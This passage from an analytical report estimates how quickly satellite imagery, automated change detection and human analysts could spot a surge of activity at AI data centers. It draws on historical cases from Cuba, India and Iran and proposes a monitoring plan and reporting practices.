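A state with its own imaging satellites doesn't have to ask a company for pictures, though a small fleet is slow. Turkey's government satellite Göktürk-1 has a resolution of 0.7 meters, according to Kelevitch, and passes over Turkey about every two days. Göktürk-2 is coarser, at 2.5 meters. A third satellite, İMECE, has a resolution finer than a meter, but Kelevitch gives no exact figure. These satellites could find a row of turbines that stayed in place, but it would take days rather than hours.

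The United States has far more. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds and runs the country's spy satellites, began launching a constellation of smaller satellites in May 2024 and had put up more than 200 by 2025. Reuters reported in 2024 that SpaceX was building hundreds of satellites for the NRO under a $1.8 billion contract. The NRO has said the larger fleet will pass over places more often and deliver information faster, but it hasn't published how many of the satellites take images.

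If 100 of them had cameras and each passed over the example site as often as a SkySat does, they would make about 29 daylight passes a day, or one every 25 minutes over a 12-hour day. The average wait for a pass would then hardly matter, although cloud could still block all of them.

The NRO's older, larger satellites probably take sharper pictures than any company sells. In August 2019, President Trump posted a photograph of a failed Iranian rocket launch, and outside analysts estimated its resolution at about 10 centimeters. At that resolution, a chiller fan 80 centimeters wide would be eight pixels across instead of fewer than three, and an analyst could count the fans with confidence.

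In 2025, the US Space Force counted more than 500 Chinese satellites capable of surveillance and reconnaissance, including some that collect radio signals instead of images. Malagis' *EU imposes 24 hour delay on Copernicus Sentinel data* names several Chinese satellites that could replace the Sentinels, such as the Gaofen-3 radar satellites and the Gaofen-1 and Gaofen-6 optical satellites.

The Chinese satellite Yaogan-41 carries a camera about 36,000 kilometers up and stays over the Indo-Pacific region. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, estimated its resolution at about 2.5 meters. If that estimate is right, the satellite could watch a large yard in Asia for new equipment all day in clear weather. It could not see Memphis or Abilene, which are on the other side of the Earth.

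Neither government publishes its satellites' full capabilities, their targets or the time an image takes to reach an analyst. Amateur observers track many of the orbits, so a rival can work out when some satellites will pass, but not where they will point. A government with excellent satellites still has a reason to buy commercial images, because it can show them to allies without revealing what its own satellites can do.

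## From delivered image to analyst judgment

Once an image arrives, an analyst has to compare it with earlier ones and decide what to report. The analyst may notice seven new turbines in a yard within minutes but can take days to work out why they are there, and images alone may never show the reason.

### Quick looks and longer studies

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Geospatial Intelligence in Joint Operations* (2017), a manual of US military doctrine, divides the reading of images into three phases. The last column of the table applies them to the example site.

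| Phase | Time allowed | Purpose | What it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Up to 24 hours | Spot changes of immediate significance | "Seven turbines have appeared since yesterday" |
| Second | 1 to 7 days | Answer specific questions, often with other kinds of intelligence | "The turbines are running, although the grid connection still works" |
| Third | No limit | Describe an installation in depth | The baseline, including the site's capacity and normal variation |

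The earlier worked example allows 24 hours for analysis, which is the upper limit for a first look. That is enough time to report a change but probably not to explain it. A fuller reading could take up to seven days, a quarter of the 28-day dash. The long study is useful only if the analyst finishes it before the dash begins.

A first look can take much less than 24 hours. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite images for the US government, runs an operations center that checks new images overnight. According to NGA, the center can pass on a spoken warning within seconds or minutes and a written product before morning.

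A fuller reading of an image can come well after the first look, as it did before the Cuban missile crisis. On August 29, 1962, an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet weapons arriving in Cuba. Minutes after the film reached the light table, an interpreter reportedly shouted that he had found an antiaircraft missile site (Holland, 2005, *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*). Two days after the flight, the president's daily briefing listed at least seven such sites.

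A more detailed reading of the same film took longer and at first raised a false alarm. According to *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba* (Lehman, 1962), an internal review, analysts suspected another kind of missile site at Banes, on the northeastern coast. They thought its missiles might be able to strike targets on land, and the CIA told the president so on September 6. By September 14, with pictures from a second flight, they had concluded that the missiles were short-range weapons for defending the coast.

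The analysts recognized the antiaircraft sites quickly because they knew what such sites looked like. They had never identified an equivalent of the Banes weapon in U-2 pictures of the Soviet Union, so they needed another eight days to identify it. A dash would be more like the Banes case, because analysts have many pictures of turbines and trucks but no public collection shows data centers known to have been in a dash.

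### What software does with a new image

Automated change detection usually takes five steps:

1. The software aligns the new image with an older one, so that each spot on the ground falls on the same pixel in both.
2. It adjusts the brightness to allow for haze and the height of the sun.
3. It compares the two images. Simple programs subtract one from the other, while newer ones use a neural network trained to disregard shadows and seasons.
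4. It groups the changed pixels into objects and labels them, for example as trucks or new construction.
5. It sends an alert if an object is large enough, or of a type that the analyst has asked about.

Small errors in aligning two images can produce large false changes. A 1-meter misalignment along a 300-meter wall can create a 300-square-meter strip of apparent change, about seven times the area of a truck. Differences in viewing angle cause similar errors.

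The best-known system for this kind of work is Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017. NGA took over the parts that analyze images in 2023. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says that Maven automatically detects and identifies objects in images and video. By May 2025 it had 20,000 active users, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025), and NGA's director, Frank Whitworth, said it had made choosing targets in exercises substantially faster. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says* reports that analysts sorted through 40 percent more images in a year with its help.

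These figures measure volume and speed, but not the share of changes that Maven misses or how often it raises a false alert. An analyst watching a few known sites needs those numbers most. Joshua Clymer reported the misses in his experiment with an image classifier, but he tested whether software could find data centers, not whether it could notice changes at them.

NGA tests models before relying on them. By mid-2025 it had accredited two for analyzing images, one of them within Maven, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* (2025). ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026) reports that the agency has since invited companies to submit models that track changes at particular places. That process takes 90 days, more than three times as long as the dash, so a government would need to get its software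 approved in advance.

People still do much of the routine image analysis. In March 2026, NGA asked companies for ways to automatically extract features such as buildings and roads from images, partly to reduce manual analysis (Defence Blog, *U.S. NGA moves to replace manual geospatial analysis with AI*, 2026). Some NGA products already reach senior officials without a human analyst's involvement. Freedberg (2025) reports that NGA labels them "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) so that readers know how they were made.

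Software's main advantage in watching a known data center is that it can check every image, including the hundreds in which nothing has happened. It can count vehicles equally carefully at any hour. It should also be good at recognizing turbines, because developers can train it on thousands of pictures of them, but they have no labeled examples of a dash. The software can report that seven turbines have appeared, but an analyst still has to judge whether they are there for a dash, a heat wave or a late grid connection.

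### What one alert is worth

Suppose software checks one image a day of each of 50 data centers, and on a day without a dash it has a 1 percent chance of raising an alert anyway. In a 30-day month, that makes:

50 sites × 30 days × 0.01 = 15 false alerts

One false alert every two days is a manageable workload. The harder problem is deciding how seriously to take each one.

Bayes' rule gives the answer:

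Chance of a dash, given an alert = (D × p) ÷ (D × p + F × (1 − p))

Here p is the chance that a dash is under way at a given site on a given day, before anyone looks at the image. D is the chance of an alert if there is a dash, and F is the chance of an alert if there isn't.

If one of the 50 sites has a 28-day dash once every ten years, 28 of the 182,500 site-days in that decade fall within the dash, so p is about 1 in 6,500. If the software raises an alert on 80 percent of the days in a dash, it will produce about 22 true alerts and 1,825 false ones over the decade, so 1.2 percent of its alerts will come from a dash.

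Even that estimate is optimistic for the earliest warning, because many programs compare each image with the previous one and would flag the turbines only on the day they arrived. There would then be at most one true alert in the decade, and the chance that a given alert was true would be about 1 in 2,300.

The 1 percent false-alarm rate may also be an underestimate. If every site had maintenance trucks in its yard on one day in twenty, as in the earlier example, a program that flagged them each time would raise 75 alerts a month for the trucks. These alerts would be correct in the sense that something had changed. An analyst could tell the program to ignore trucks, but then it would also miss trucks delivering chips.

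Repeated alerts from one site are more informative than a single alert if they have separate causes. With a 1 percent false alert rate and independent errors, an ordinary site has about a 0.3 percent chance of producing three or more false alerts in 28 days. A site in a dash would typically produce three alerts within four days. But in practice, false alerts are often not independent. A rented chiller that stays in the yard for three weeks can trigger an alert every day, and the analyst learns nothing new from the repeats.

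The value of an alert also depends on what the analyst already knows. If intercepted messages or a political crisis have persuaded the analyst that there is a 5 percent chance of a dash at one site, the same alert would raise that chance to 81 percent.

### Seven images for a faint change

A rise in heat is a matter of degree, unlike the presence of turbines in the yard, so the analyst has to decide whether the latest readings are higher than the site's normal variation can explain.

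Suppose the dash raises a thermal reading by one standard deviation, the normal scatter of readings from one image to the next. A single high reading is weak evidence, because an unchanged site would often produce one by chance. Averaging several images helps because the random errors partly cancel. The scatter of the average is the scatter of one image divided by the square root of the number of images.

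The analyst must also choose how often to be wrong. If the chance of a false alarm is to be no more than 5 percent, the average has to exceed its normal value by 1.64 times its own scatter. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise, the rise must be large enough to put the expected average another 0.84 times the scatter above that threshold. Together these give:

Images needed = ((1.64 + 0.84) × scatter ÷ rise)²

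When the rise equals the scatter, the analyst needs about 6.2 images, which rounds up to seven. At one usable image every three days, collecting them takes three weeks and leaves one week of the dash. The chance of detecting the rise would be 26 percent with one image and 64 percent with four.

The number of images depends strongly on how large the rise is compared with the scatter:

| Rise ÷ scatter | Images needed | Time at one every three days |
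|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1 | 3 days |
| 1.5 | 3 | 9 days |
| 1 | 7 | 21 days |
| 0.5 | 25 | 75 days |

In the most favorable case described earlier, the chillers' average reading rose by 2.5 degrees Celsius. If a comparison with a nearby parking lot cut the error to 1 degree, a single image would be enough. Without that comparison, the error was 1.7 degrees, and the analyst would need three images. If the fans sped up and kept the surfaces at the same temperature, additional images would not help.

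A 5 percent false-alarm rate is also too high for anyone watching many sites, because testing 50 unchanged sites once each would produce an average of 2.5 false alarms. Cutting the rate to 1 percent and raising the chance of detection to 90 percent would require 14 images and 42 days, and the dash would be over by then.

The formula assumes that the images are independent and that the normal value is known precisely. Readings taken during the same week of hot weather share much of their error. If half of each reading's error carried over to the next, seven images would give only about as much information as three independent ones. If the normal value had to be estimated from only 12 comparable images taken before the dash, the analyst would need 13 new images instead of seven. Many sites would have that few earlier thermal images, or none.

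### How long it took in Cuba, India and Iran

Satellite and spy-plane pictures have supplied evidence in several crises where days or hours mattered. Three of them show very different causes of delay.

| Case | Picture taken | Picture read | Action | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962 | October 14 | October 15, about six hours after the film arrived | President told on October 16; naval quarantine announced on October 22 | No flight over the area for weeks |
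| Indian nuclear test, 1998 | About six hours before the test on May 11 | Experienced analysts saw it after the test | None before the test | Too few people reading images, and Indian concealment |
| Trucks at Fordow, Iran, 2025 | June 19 and 20 | In public, around June 22; government times not released | US strike on June 22, with no public sign that the trucks prompted it | Unclear purpose of the trucks |

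In Cuba, analysts read the pictures quickly but had to wait a long time to get them. Holland dates the first recognizable missile equipment near the town of San Cristóbal to September 17 or 18. But on September 10, senior officials had agreed to keep the U-2 flights away from most of the island, because they feared Cuba's new antiaircraft missiles would shoot one down. The CIA also canceled flights when forecasters expected clouds to cover more than a quarter of the sky.

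The president approved a flight over San Cristóbal on October 9, and it took five more days to get suitable weather and train an air force pilot on the CIA's more powerful version of the plane. The plane then took 928 photographs in six minutes. NGA's *13 Days Over Cuba* recounts that the film reached the interpreters just before 10 a.m. on October 15. They announced shortly before 4 p.m. that they had found medium-range ballistic missiles.

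A 28-day dash that began on September 17 would have ended on the day analysts read the film. Satellites remove the risk to a pilot, but an analyst today could still lose weeks to cloud cover or a company's decision to withhold images.

President Kennedy then took six days to choose and announce a response. Holland argues that if analysts had discovered the missiles a week to ten days later, they would have immediately judged some of them ready to launch. The president would have had less freedom to choose a quarantine over an attack. A warning in the last week of a dash could similarly limit a government's options.

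CBS News' *How Did CIA Miss Nuclear Blasts?*, citing the *Washington Post*, says that a satellite recorded clear evidence of India's nuclear test preparations six hours before the explosions. The analysts responsible for India were off duty and didn't see it until they came to work, which was too late.

Rediff's *Why the CIA failed to detect plans for Pokhran* (1998), also based on newspaper reports, gives a different account, in which an analyst saw a picture of fences coming down shortly after 3 a.m., but experienced officers took nearly five hours to arrive and review it. It adds that a satellite had recorded bulldozers near the site on May 8, three days before the test. The accounts disagree about whether anyone noticed the evidence in time, but in both, the experienced staff saw it only after the test.

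AP's *CIA searching for answers behind its India-Nuclear failure* (1998) reported that nobody senior was waiting because the earlier pictures had looked routine. India had helped make them look that way. US officials believed crews at the site stopped suspicious work while satellites were overhead. The CIA's director told lawmakers that India had also chosen a season of sandstorms, when blowing sand could block the cameras and cover vehicle tracks.

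Lack of staff made this easier. Best (1998), in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, notes that the agencies watched the site regularly but not constantly, and collected more images than they could read. David Jeremiah, the retired admiral who led the official inquiry, said that much of the material ended up unseen "on the cutting room floor". His team later had ten analysts study the evidence for about five days. They pieced together signs that something might be happening, but similar activity had gone on at the site for years.

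Officials had known about this weakness for decades. India had also surprised the United States with a nuclear test in 1974, and a January 1975 memo described in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson, 2006) recommended making sure that interpreters read the images other analysts had requested. NGA's overnight center and automated alerts address this problem directly and would probably have got the picture of the fences to someone sooner. They would have been less help with the earlier pictures, in which nothing seemed unusual.

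Satellite images of Iran's Fordow uranium enrichment plant in June 2025 were clear but hard to interpret. On June 19, six days after Israel began bombing Iran, a Vantor satellite photographed 16 cargo trucks on the road to the underground plant. By the next day, most of them had moved about a kilometer away, and bulldozers and other trucks stood near the tunnel entrance. The images became widely known only after American bombers struck the plant early on June 22.

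The trucks might have been taking enriched uranium away or bringing soil to protect the tunnels. Later images of soil piled in the entrances supported the second explanation, as did President Trump's statement that the vehicles belonged to workers covering the shafts. But the images could not rule out that crews had removed something before sealing the tunnels. A hundred trucks at a data center would be similarly ambiguous, and the next image would be even less likely to show what they had been doing.

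### Evidence from outside the image

In Cuba, the United States used other intelligence to decide where to photograph and to confirm what the photographs showed. A Cuban agent had reported secret work in the mountains near San Cristóbal, and two refugees had described large missiles heading west from Havana. Once the film came in, interpreters compared what they saw with Soviet weapons manuals supplied by the spy Oleg Penkovsky and with photographs attachés had taken at parades in Moscow. According to NGA, the manuals and parade photographs gave interpreters the measurements they needed to identify the missiles with confidence.

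An analyst watching a data center can collect reference material in advance, such as manufacturers' drawings of turbines and chillers or ground photographs of the rival's other sites. These help identify equipment, but judging its purpose requires evidence about people and decisions, such as intercepted orders, an informant's report or complaints from customers who have lost access to the chips.

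That kind of evidence can also correct an alarming reading of an image. In late 1995, American analysts saw what looked like preparations for a nuclear test in India. Burr (2013), who edited the declassified records, says they puzzled over cables that seemed to change shape between pictures, perhaps only because the camera angle had changed. In January 1996, a State Department analyst concluded that Prime Minister Narasimha Rao was probably letting his scientists prepare for a test without authorizing one. The analyst was right, although American pressure may also have influenced Rao.

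The analyst had used Rao's cautious record and India's economic interests to interpret activity that could not be explained from the images. Similar reasoning failed two years later. A new governing party had promised in its manifesto to adopt nuclear weapons, but Indian officials gave reassuring answers and American analysts assumed the government would not accept the cost of sanctions. According to Best, this reflected a tendency to dismiss actions that seem irrational from outside.

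The 1995 warning to India also had a drawback. The US ambassador showed a senior Indian official a satellite photograph of the test site, and Burr notes that India concealed its preparations far better in 1998. Similarly, a government that stops a rival's dash by showing it a picture of new turbines may also teach the rival how to hide a later attempt.

Bayes' rule can combine such evidence with an image. The single alert in the earlier example left a 1.2 percent chance of a dash. If the analyst then obtains a message canceling the site's customer contracts without explanation, and judges such a message 100 times more likely during a dash than at other times, the chance rises to about 55 percent. If the analyst instead finds a year-old order for the turbines, and judges it ten times more likely without a dash, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent. Both ratios are guesses, and a rival that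 expected surveillance could forge the order.

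## Total time from the start of a dash to a judgment

The five delays can be combined into one timetable for the example site. The timetable ends when the analyst can report a specific physical change, such as seven new turbines or a hall that has started running. To judge that the change indicates a dash, the analyst needs other evidence, which may come earlier, later or not at all.

The timetable covers a dry version of the site, with Abilene's weather, and a cloudy version, with Gui'an's. Over the year, about 69 percent of satellite passes are clear in the dry version and about 23 percent in the cloudy one.

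### The middle case

Suppose crews have the turbines in place five days into the dash, and heat from newly busy chips shows outdoors after six hours. The analyst gets one attempt a day at a daylight image, about eight radar passes a day and a thermal pass every second night. Delivery takes 90 minutes and analysis takes a day. One image is enough to establish that there are new turbines or that a hall is running. Establishing a rise in load across the whole site takes seven images if the rise is no larger than the normal scatter of the readings.

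| Change and sensor | Site | Until visible | Wait for a pass | Further wait for usable views | Delivery | Analysis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New turbines, radar | Either | 5 days | 1.5 hours | None | 1.5 hours | 1 day | 6 days |
| New turbines, daylight | Dry | 5 days | 12 hours | 17 hours | 1.5 hours | 1 day | 7 days |
| New turbines, daylight | Cloudy | 5 days | 12 hours | 5.4 days | 1.5 hours | 1 day | 12 days |
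| Idle hall switched on, thermal | Dry | 6 hours | 1 day | 1 day | 1.5 hours | 1 day | 3 days |
| Idle hall switched on, thermal | Cloudy | 6 hours | 1 day | 7.8 days | 1.5 hours | 1 day | 10 days |
| Load raised from 70 to 95 percent, thermal | Dry | 6 hours | 1 day | 18.4 days | 1.5 hours | 1 day | 21 days |
| Load raised from 70 to 95 percent, thermal | Cloudy | 6 hours | 1 day | 60 days | – | – | Not detected |
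| Full chips moved to new work | Either | Never | – | – | – | – | Not detected |

When the rival adds turbines, most of the delay is the time it takes to install them, which the analyst can't shorten. At the cloudy site, radar lets the analyst count seven large metal objects about six days before a daylight image confirms that they are turbines.

The idle hall gives the quickest warning at the dry site because the heat appears within hours. At the cloudy site, a few very long waits raise the average. Half the time, one of the first three night passes is clear, so the image comes within about five days. In winter, however, there is a 14 percent chance that none of the 14 night passes during the dash is clear.

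Collecting seven images takes almost all the time needed to judge the rise in load. Even the dry site's estimate of 21 days may be optimistic, because it relies on sunshine records. If only the 41 percent of days that NOAA classes as clear gave good readings, collecting seven images would take about 34 days, which is longer than the dash.

The thermal rows use the earlier estimate of one HotSat-2 night pass every two days. This is consistent with the revisit intervals in ESA's *About HotSat-1*, which describes the satellite's predecessor. WMO's *Satellite* lists HotSat-2 as crossing the equator at noon, so its night passes come around midnight. Limiting the camera's tilt to 30 degrees would give sharper images but halve the number of passes, and collecting seven clear images would then take longer than the dash.

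ESA also puts HotSat-1's sensitivity at 2 degrees Celsius or better, which could be much coarser than the 0.5 degrees assumed earlier for HotSat-2. This hardly affects the site's average temperature, because averaging 490 pixels cuts a random error of 2 degrees to less than 0.1. But without reference points on the ground, a HotSat-1 image could be about 30 meters, or nearly nine pixels, out of place, so the analyst has to align each image with known buildings before deciding which row of chillers is warm.

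### Best and worst totals

In the best case, the turbines are in place after one day, or the heat shows after three hours. A satellite passes over within the next hour while the sky is clear, delivery takes 11 minutes, and a first look takes an hour. The rise in load is large enough to show in one image. The same can happen at the cloudy site, but fewer than one in four passes there are clear.

In the worst case, the turbines arrive after 14 days, or the idle hall needs 14 days of testing before it runs. The analyst waits a full interval for a satellite pass in the cloudiest season, then waits out a cloudy spell that only about one in twenty exceeds. Image delivery takes six hours, and the analyst needs seven days to reach a judgment. For the rise in load, the worst case also assumes that the operator speeds up the fans so that the chillers get no warmer.

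| Change and sensor | Dry: best | Dry: middle | Dry: worst | Cloudy: best | Cloudy: middle | Cloudy: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New turbines, radar | 1 day | 6 days | 21 days | 1 day | 6 days | 21 days |
| New turbines, daylight | 1 day | 7 days | 26 days | 1 day | 12 days | Not detected |
| Idle hall, thermal | 5 hours | 3 days | Not detected | 5 hours | 10 days | Not detected |
| Load from 70 to 95 percent, thermal | 5 hours | 21 days | Not detected | 5 hours | Not detected | Not detected |
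| Full chips moved to new work | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |

"Not detected" means no judgment within 28 days. In the worst case, the idle hall at the dry site misses that limit by only a day, so a quicker analysis would bring it within the limit, but no change to the timetable would do so for the case in the last row.

A judgment on day 26 counts as a detection here, but it would leave a government only two days to respond. Kennedy took six days to choose and announce a response in 1962. A government that needed six days would have to receive the judgment by day 22. The middle case for the rise in load at the dry site only just meets that deadline.

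### Changes that save days and changes that save minutes

The next table starts from the middle case and alters one thing at a time.

| Alteration | Case | Dry site | Cloudy site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery in 11 minutes instead of 90 | Any detected change | 79 minutes sooner | 79 minutes sooner |
| Twice the thermal satellites | Idle hall | 20 hours sooner | 2.9 days sooner |
| Twice the thermal satellites | Load from 70 to 95 percent | 9.5 days sooner | Still not detected |
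| A weekly check instead of a daily one | New turbines, daylight | 5.4 days later | Not detected |
| A 14-day hold on images | New turbines, daylight | 14 days later | 14 days later |
| One confirming image (two in all) instead of seven | Load from 70 to 95 percent | 14.5 days sooner | Judgment on day 19 |

Faster delivery is the one improvement here that saves only minutes.

A second thermal satellite would allow a pass every night instead of every second night, if the two took turns. This is close to happening, since HotSat-3 has returned its first images. Nightly passes would save at most 9.5 days in judging the rise in load, because readings from consecutive nights share more of their error than readings taken days apart.

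Further satellites, such as the ten or more that SatVu plans, would add less because many of their passes would fall on the same night, under the same cloud and with the same error in the air temperature. At the cloudy site, it would still take about a month to get seven separate clear nights.

Adding more daylight satellites has the same weakness. Via Satellite's *Vantor Introduces New Satellite Classes for High Resolution Imaging, Frequent Revisits* (2026) describes a planned fleet called Pulse, with more than ten satellites, pixels of about 40 centimeters and a pass every 15 minutes. The first should be in service in 2027. The 15-minute figure probably applies only at certain times or places, because it would take 60 satellites at the rate of Vantor's Legions in 45-degree orbits, which each pass the example site about 1.6 times a day. Even if the figure held all day, it would cut the average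 wait for a daylight pass from 12 hours to about 3, since a change made at night could not be seen until morning. Clouds would still block the view on some passes.

Weekly checks add so much delay because each cloudy attempt means waiting another week. If the satellite company instead retries every day until it gets a clear image, the weekly schedule adds only three days at either site. An analyst who can't afford daily images should at least insist on daily retries.

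A hold causes the most delay, and it can be extended while the analyst waits, as Planet's was in March 2026. In the timetable, a 14-day hold would push the judgment on the turbines from daylight images to day 21 at the dry site and day 26 at the cloudy one. If the hold also covered thermal images, the rise in load would go undetected at both sites. But a hold by American companies would not necessarily stop radar images from ICEYE, which is Finnish, or thermal images from SatVu, which is British.

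Reporting a rise in load after two images instead of seven saves about two weeks but misses most rises. With the same 5 percent false-alarm rate, two images give a 41 percent chance of detecting a rise as large as the scatter, compared with 84 percent for seven. The analyst could sensibly treat two high readings as a reason to look for other evidence. A later normal reading should not end that search, because it is weak evidence that the load never rose.

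### A plan for watching the site

Given these totals, the best routine depends on the site's climate. At a dry site, a daily daylight close-up shows new equipment only about a day later than frequent radar would, and also identifies it. At a cloudy site, routine monitoring has to rely on radar. One radar image a day is enough for equipment that stays in place, because the average wait for an image is 12 hours.

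| What to watch | Routine | Trigger | Closer look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yard, dry site | One daylight close-up a day | New large equipment outside any known building project | Radar if cloud arrives; a thermal image to see whether turbines are running |
| Yard, cloudy site | One radar image a day, and a daylight close-up whenever the sky clears | New bright objects in two images in a row | Daily attempts at a daylight close-up until one succeeds |
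| Idle halls | A thermal image at every available night pass | Chillers 2 °C warmer than those of an idle neighbor, or as warm as those of a running one | The next night pass; a close-up for cars and crews |
| Total load | The same thermal images, averaged in sevens | An average more than 1.64 times its own scatter above normal | Transformer temperatures, running turbines, power-grid data |
| Use of chips already at full load | No useful image | None from orbit | Informants, intercepted messages, customers' complaints |

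The trigger for equipment has to exclude known construction work. In the October 2025 image of Colossus, which was already running, the Federation of American Scientists saw what were probably mobile containers in an unpaved lot and took them as a sign that construction or upgrades might be continuing. New containers in that lot would be weaker evidence of a dash than new containers beside the substation.

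The 2-degree trigger for an idle hall is low enough for the view in which a startup is hardest to see. A row of chillers that has started up should look about 7 degrees warmer from directly above, but perhaps only 3 degrees warmer at the camera's greatest tilt. If the comparison between halls has an error of 1 degree, an unchanged hall would exceed the trigger in about 2 percent of images. That would be about three false alarms a year at the dry site, each of which would require another thermal image and some of an analyst's time.

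At UP42's starting prices, a daily daylight close-up of one site costs about €106,000 a year, and a thermal image every second night costs about €207,000. The total, about €313,000 a site excluding radar, is small for a government. Capacity is a tighter limit than cost. HotSat-1 could take 200 images a day. If HotSat-2 can do the same, imaging 50 sites every second night would use an eighth of its capacity.

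Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide with more than 10 megawatts. Imaging all of them every second night would take 250 thermal images a day, more than HotSat-1's entire capacity, and most would be of ordinary data centers. The plan therefore suits a few dozen sites that analysts have already identified as capable of hosting a dash.

A watch list drawn from public records would have large gaps. Epoch AI estimated on December 3, 2026, that its database covered 46 percent of the world's working AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. A rival could run a dash at an unlisted site while every watched site stayed normal.

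For chips already at full load, the search for other evidence should begin before the dash, because no satellite image will prompt it. Scher and Thiergart rate human sources, including spies, whistleblowers and accidental leaks, as highly feasible within a year. Baker and colleagues suggest that measurements such as power draw may distinguish AI development from serving customers, though an operator could defeat this by smoothing the load.

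### What to report as uncertain

A report should first state what the images show, such as seven turbines in the yard or warm chillers on hall 4. A separate sentence should address the equipment's purpose and include the most likely innocent explanation.

The first image of the turbines shows only that they arrived after the last clear view of the yard. At the dry site that view may be a day or two old, but at the cloudy one it may date from before the dash began. A report should give the dates of both the image and the last clear view, so that readers don't assume the turbines arrived on the day they were first seen. For a rise in load, it should also give the number of readings, the size of the rise compared with the normal scatter, and the chance of a false alarm.

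"No change seen" is the easiest finding to misread, so the report should give the date of the last usable image from each sensor and name the changes those images could not have shown. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 5 percent chance a dash is under way, and that four weeks of good images would reveal 40 percent of dashes. If the images show nothing unusual, the chance falls only to about 3 percent. The 40 percent is a guess, and it should be lower for a site whose chips were already fully in use.
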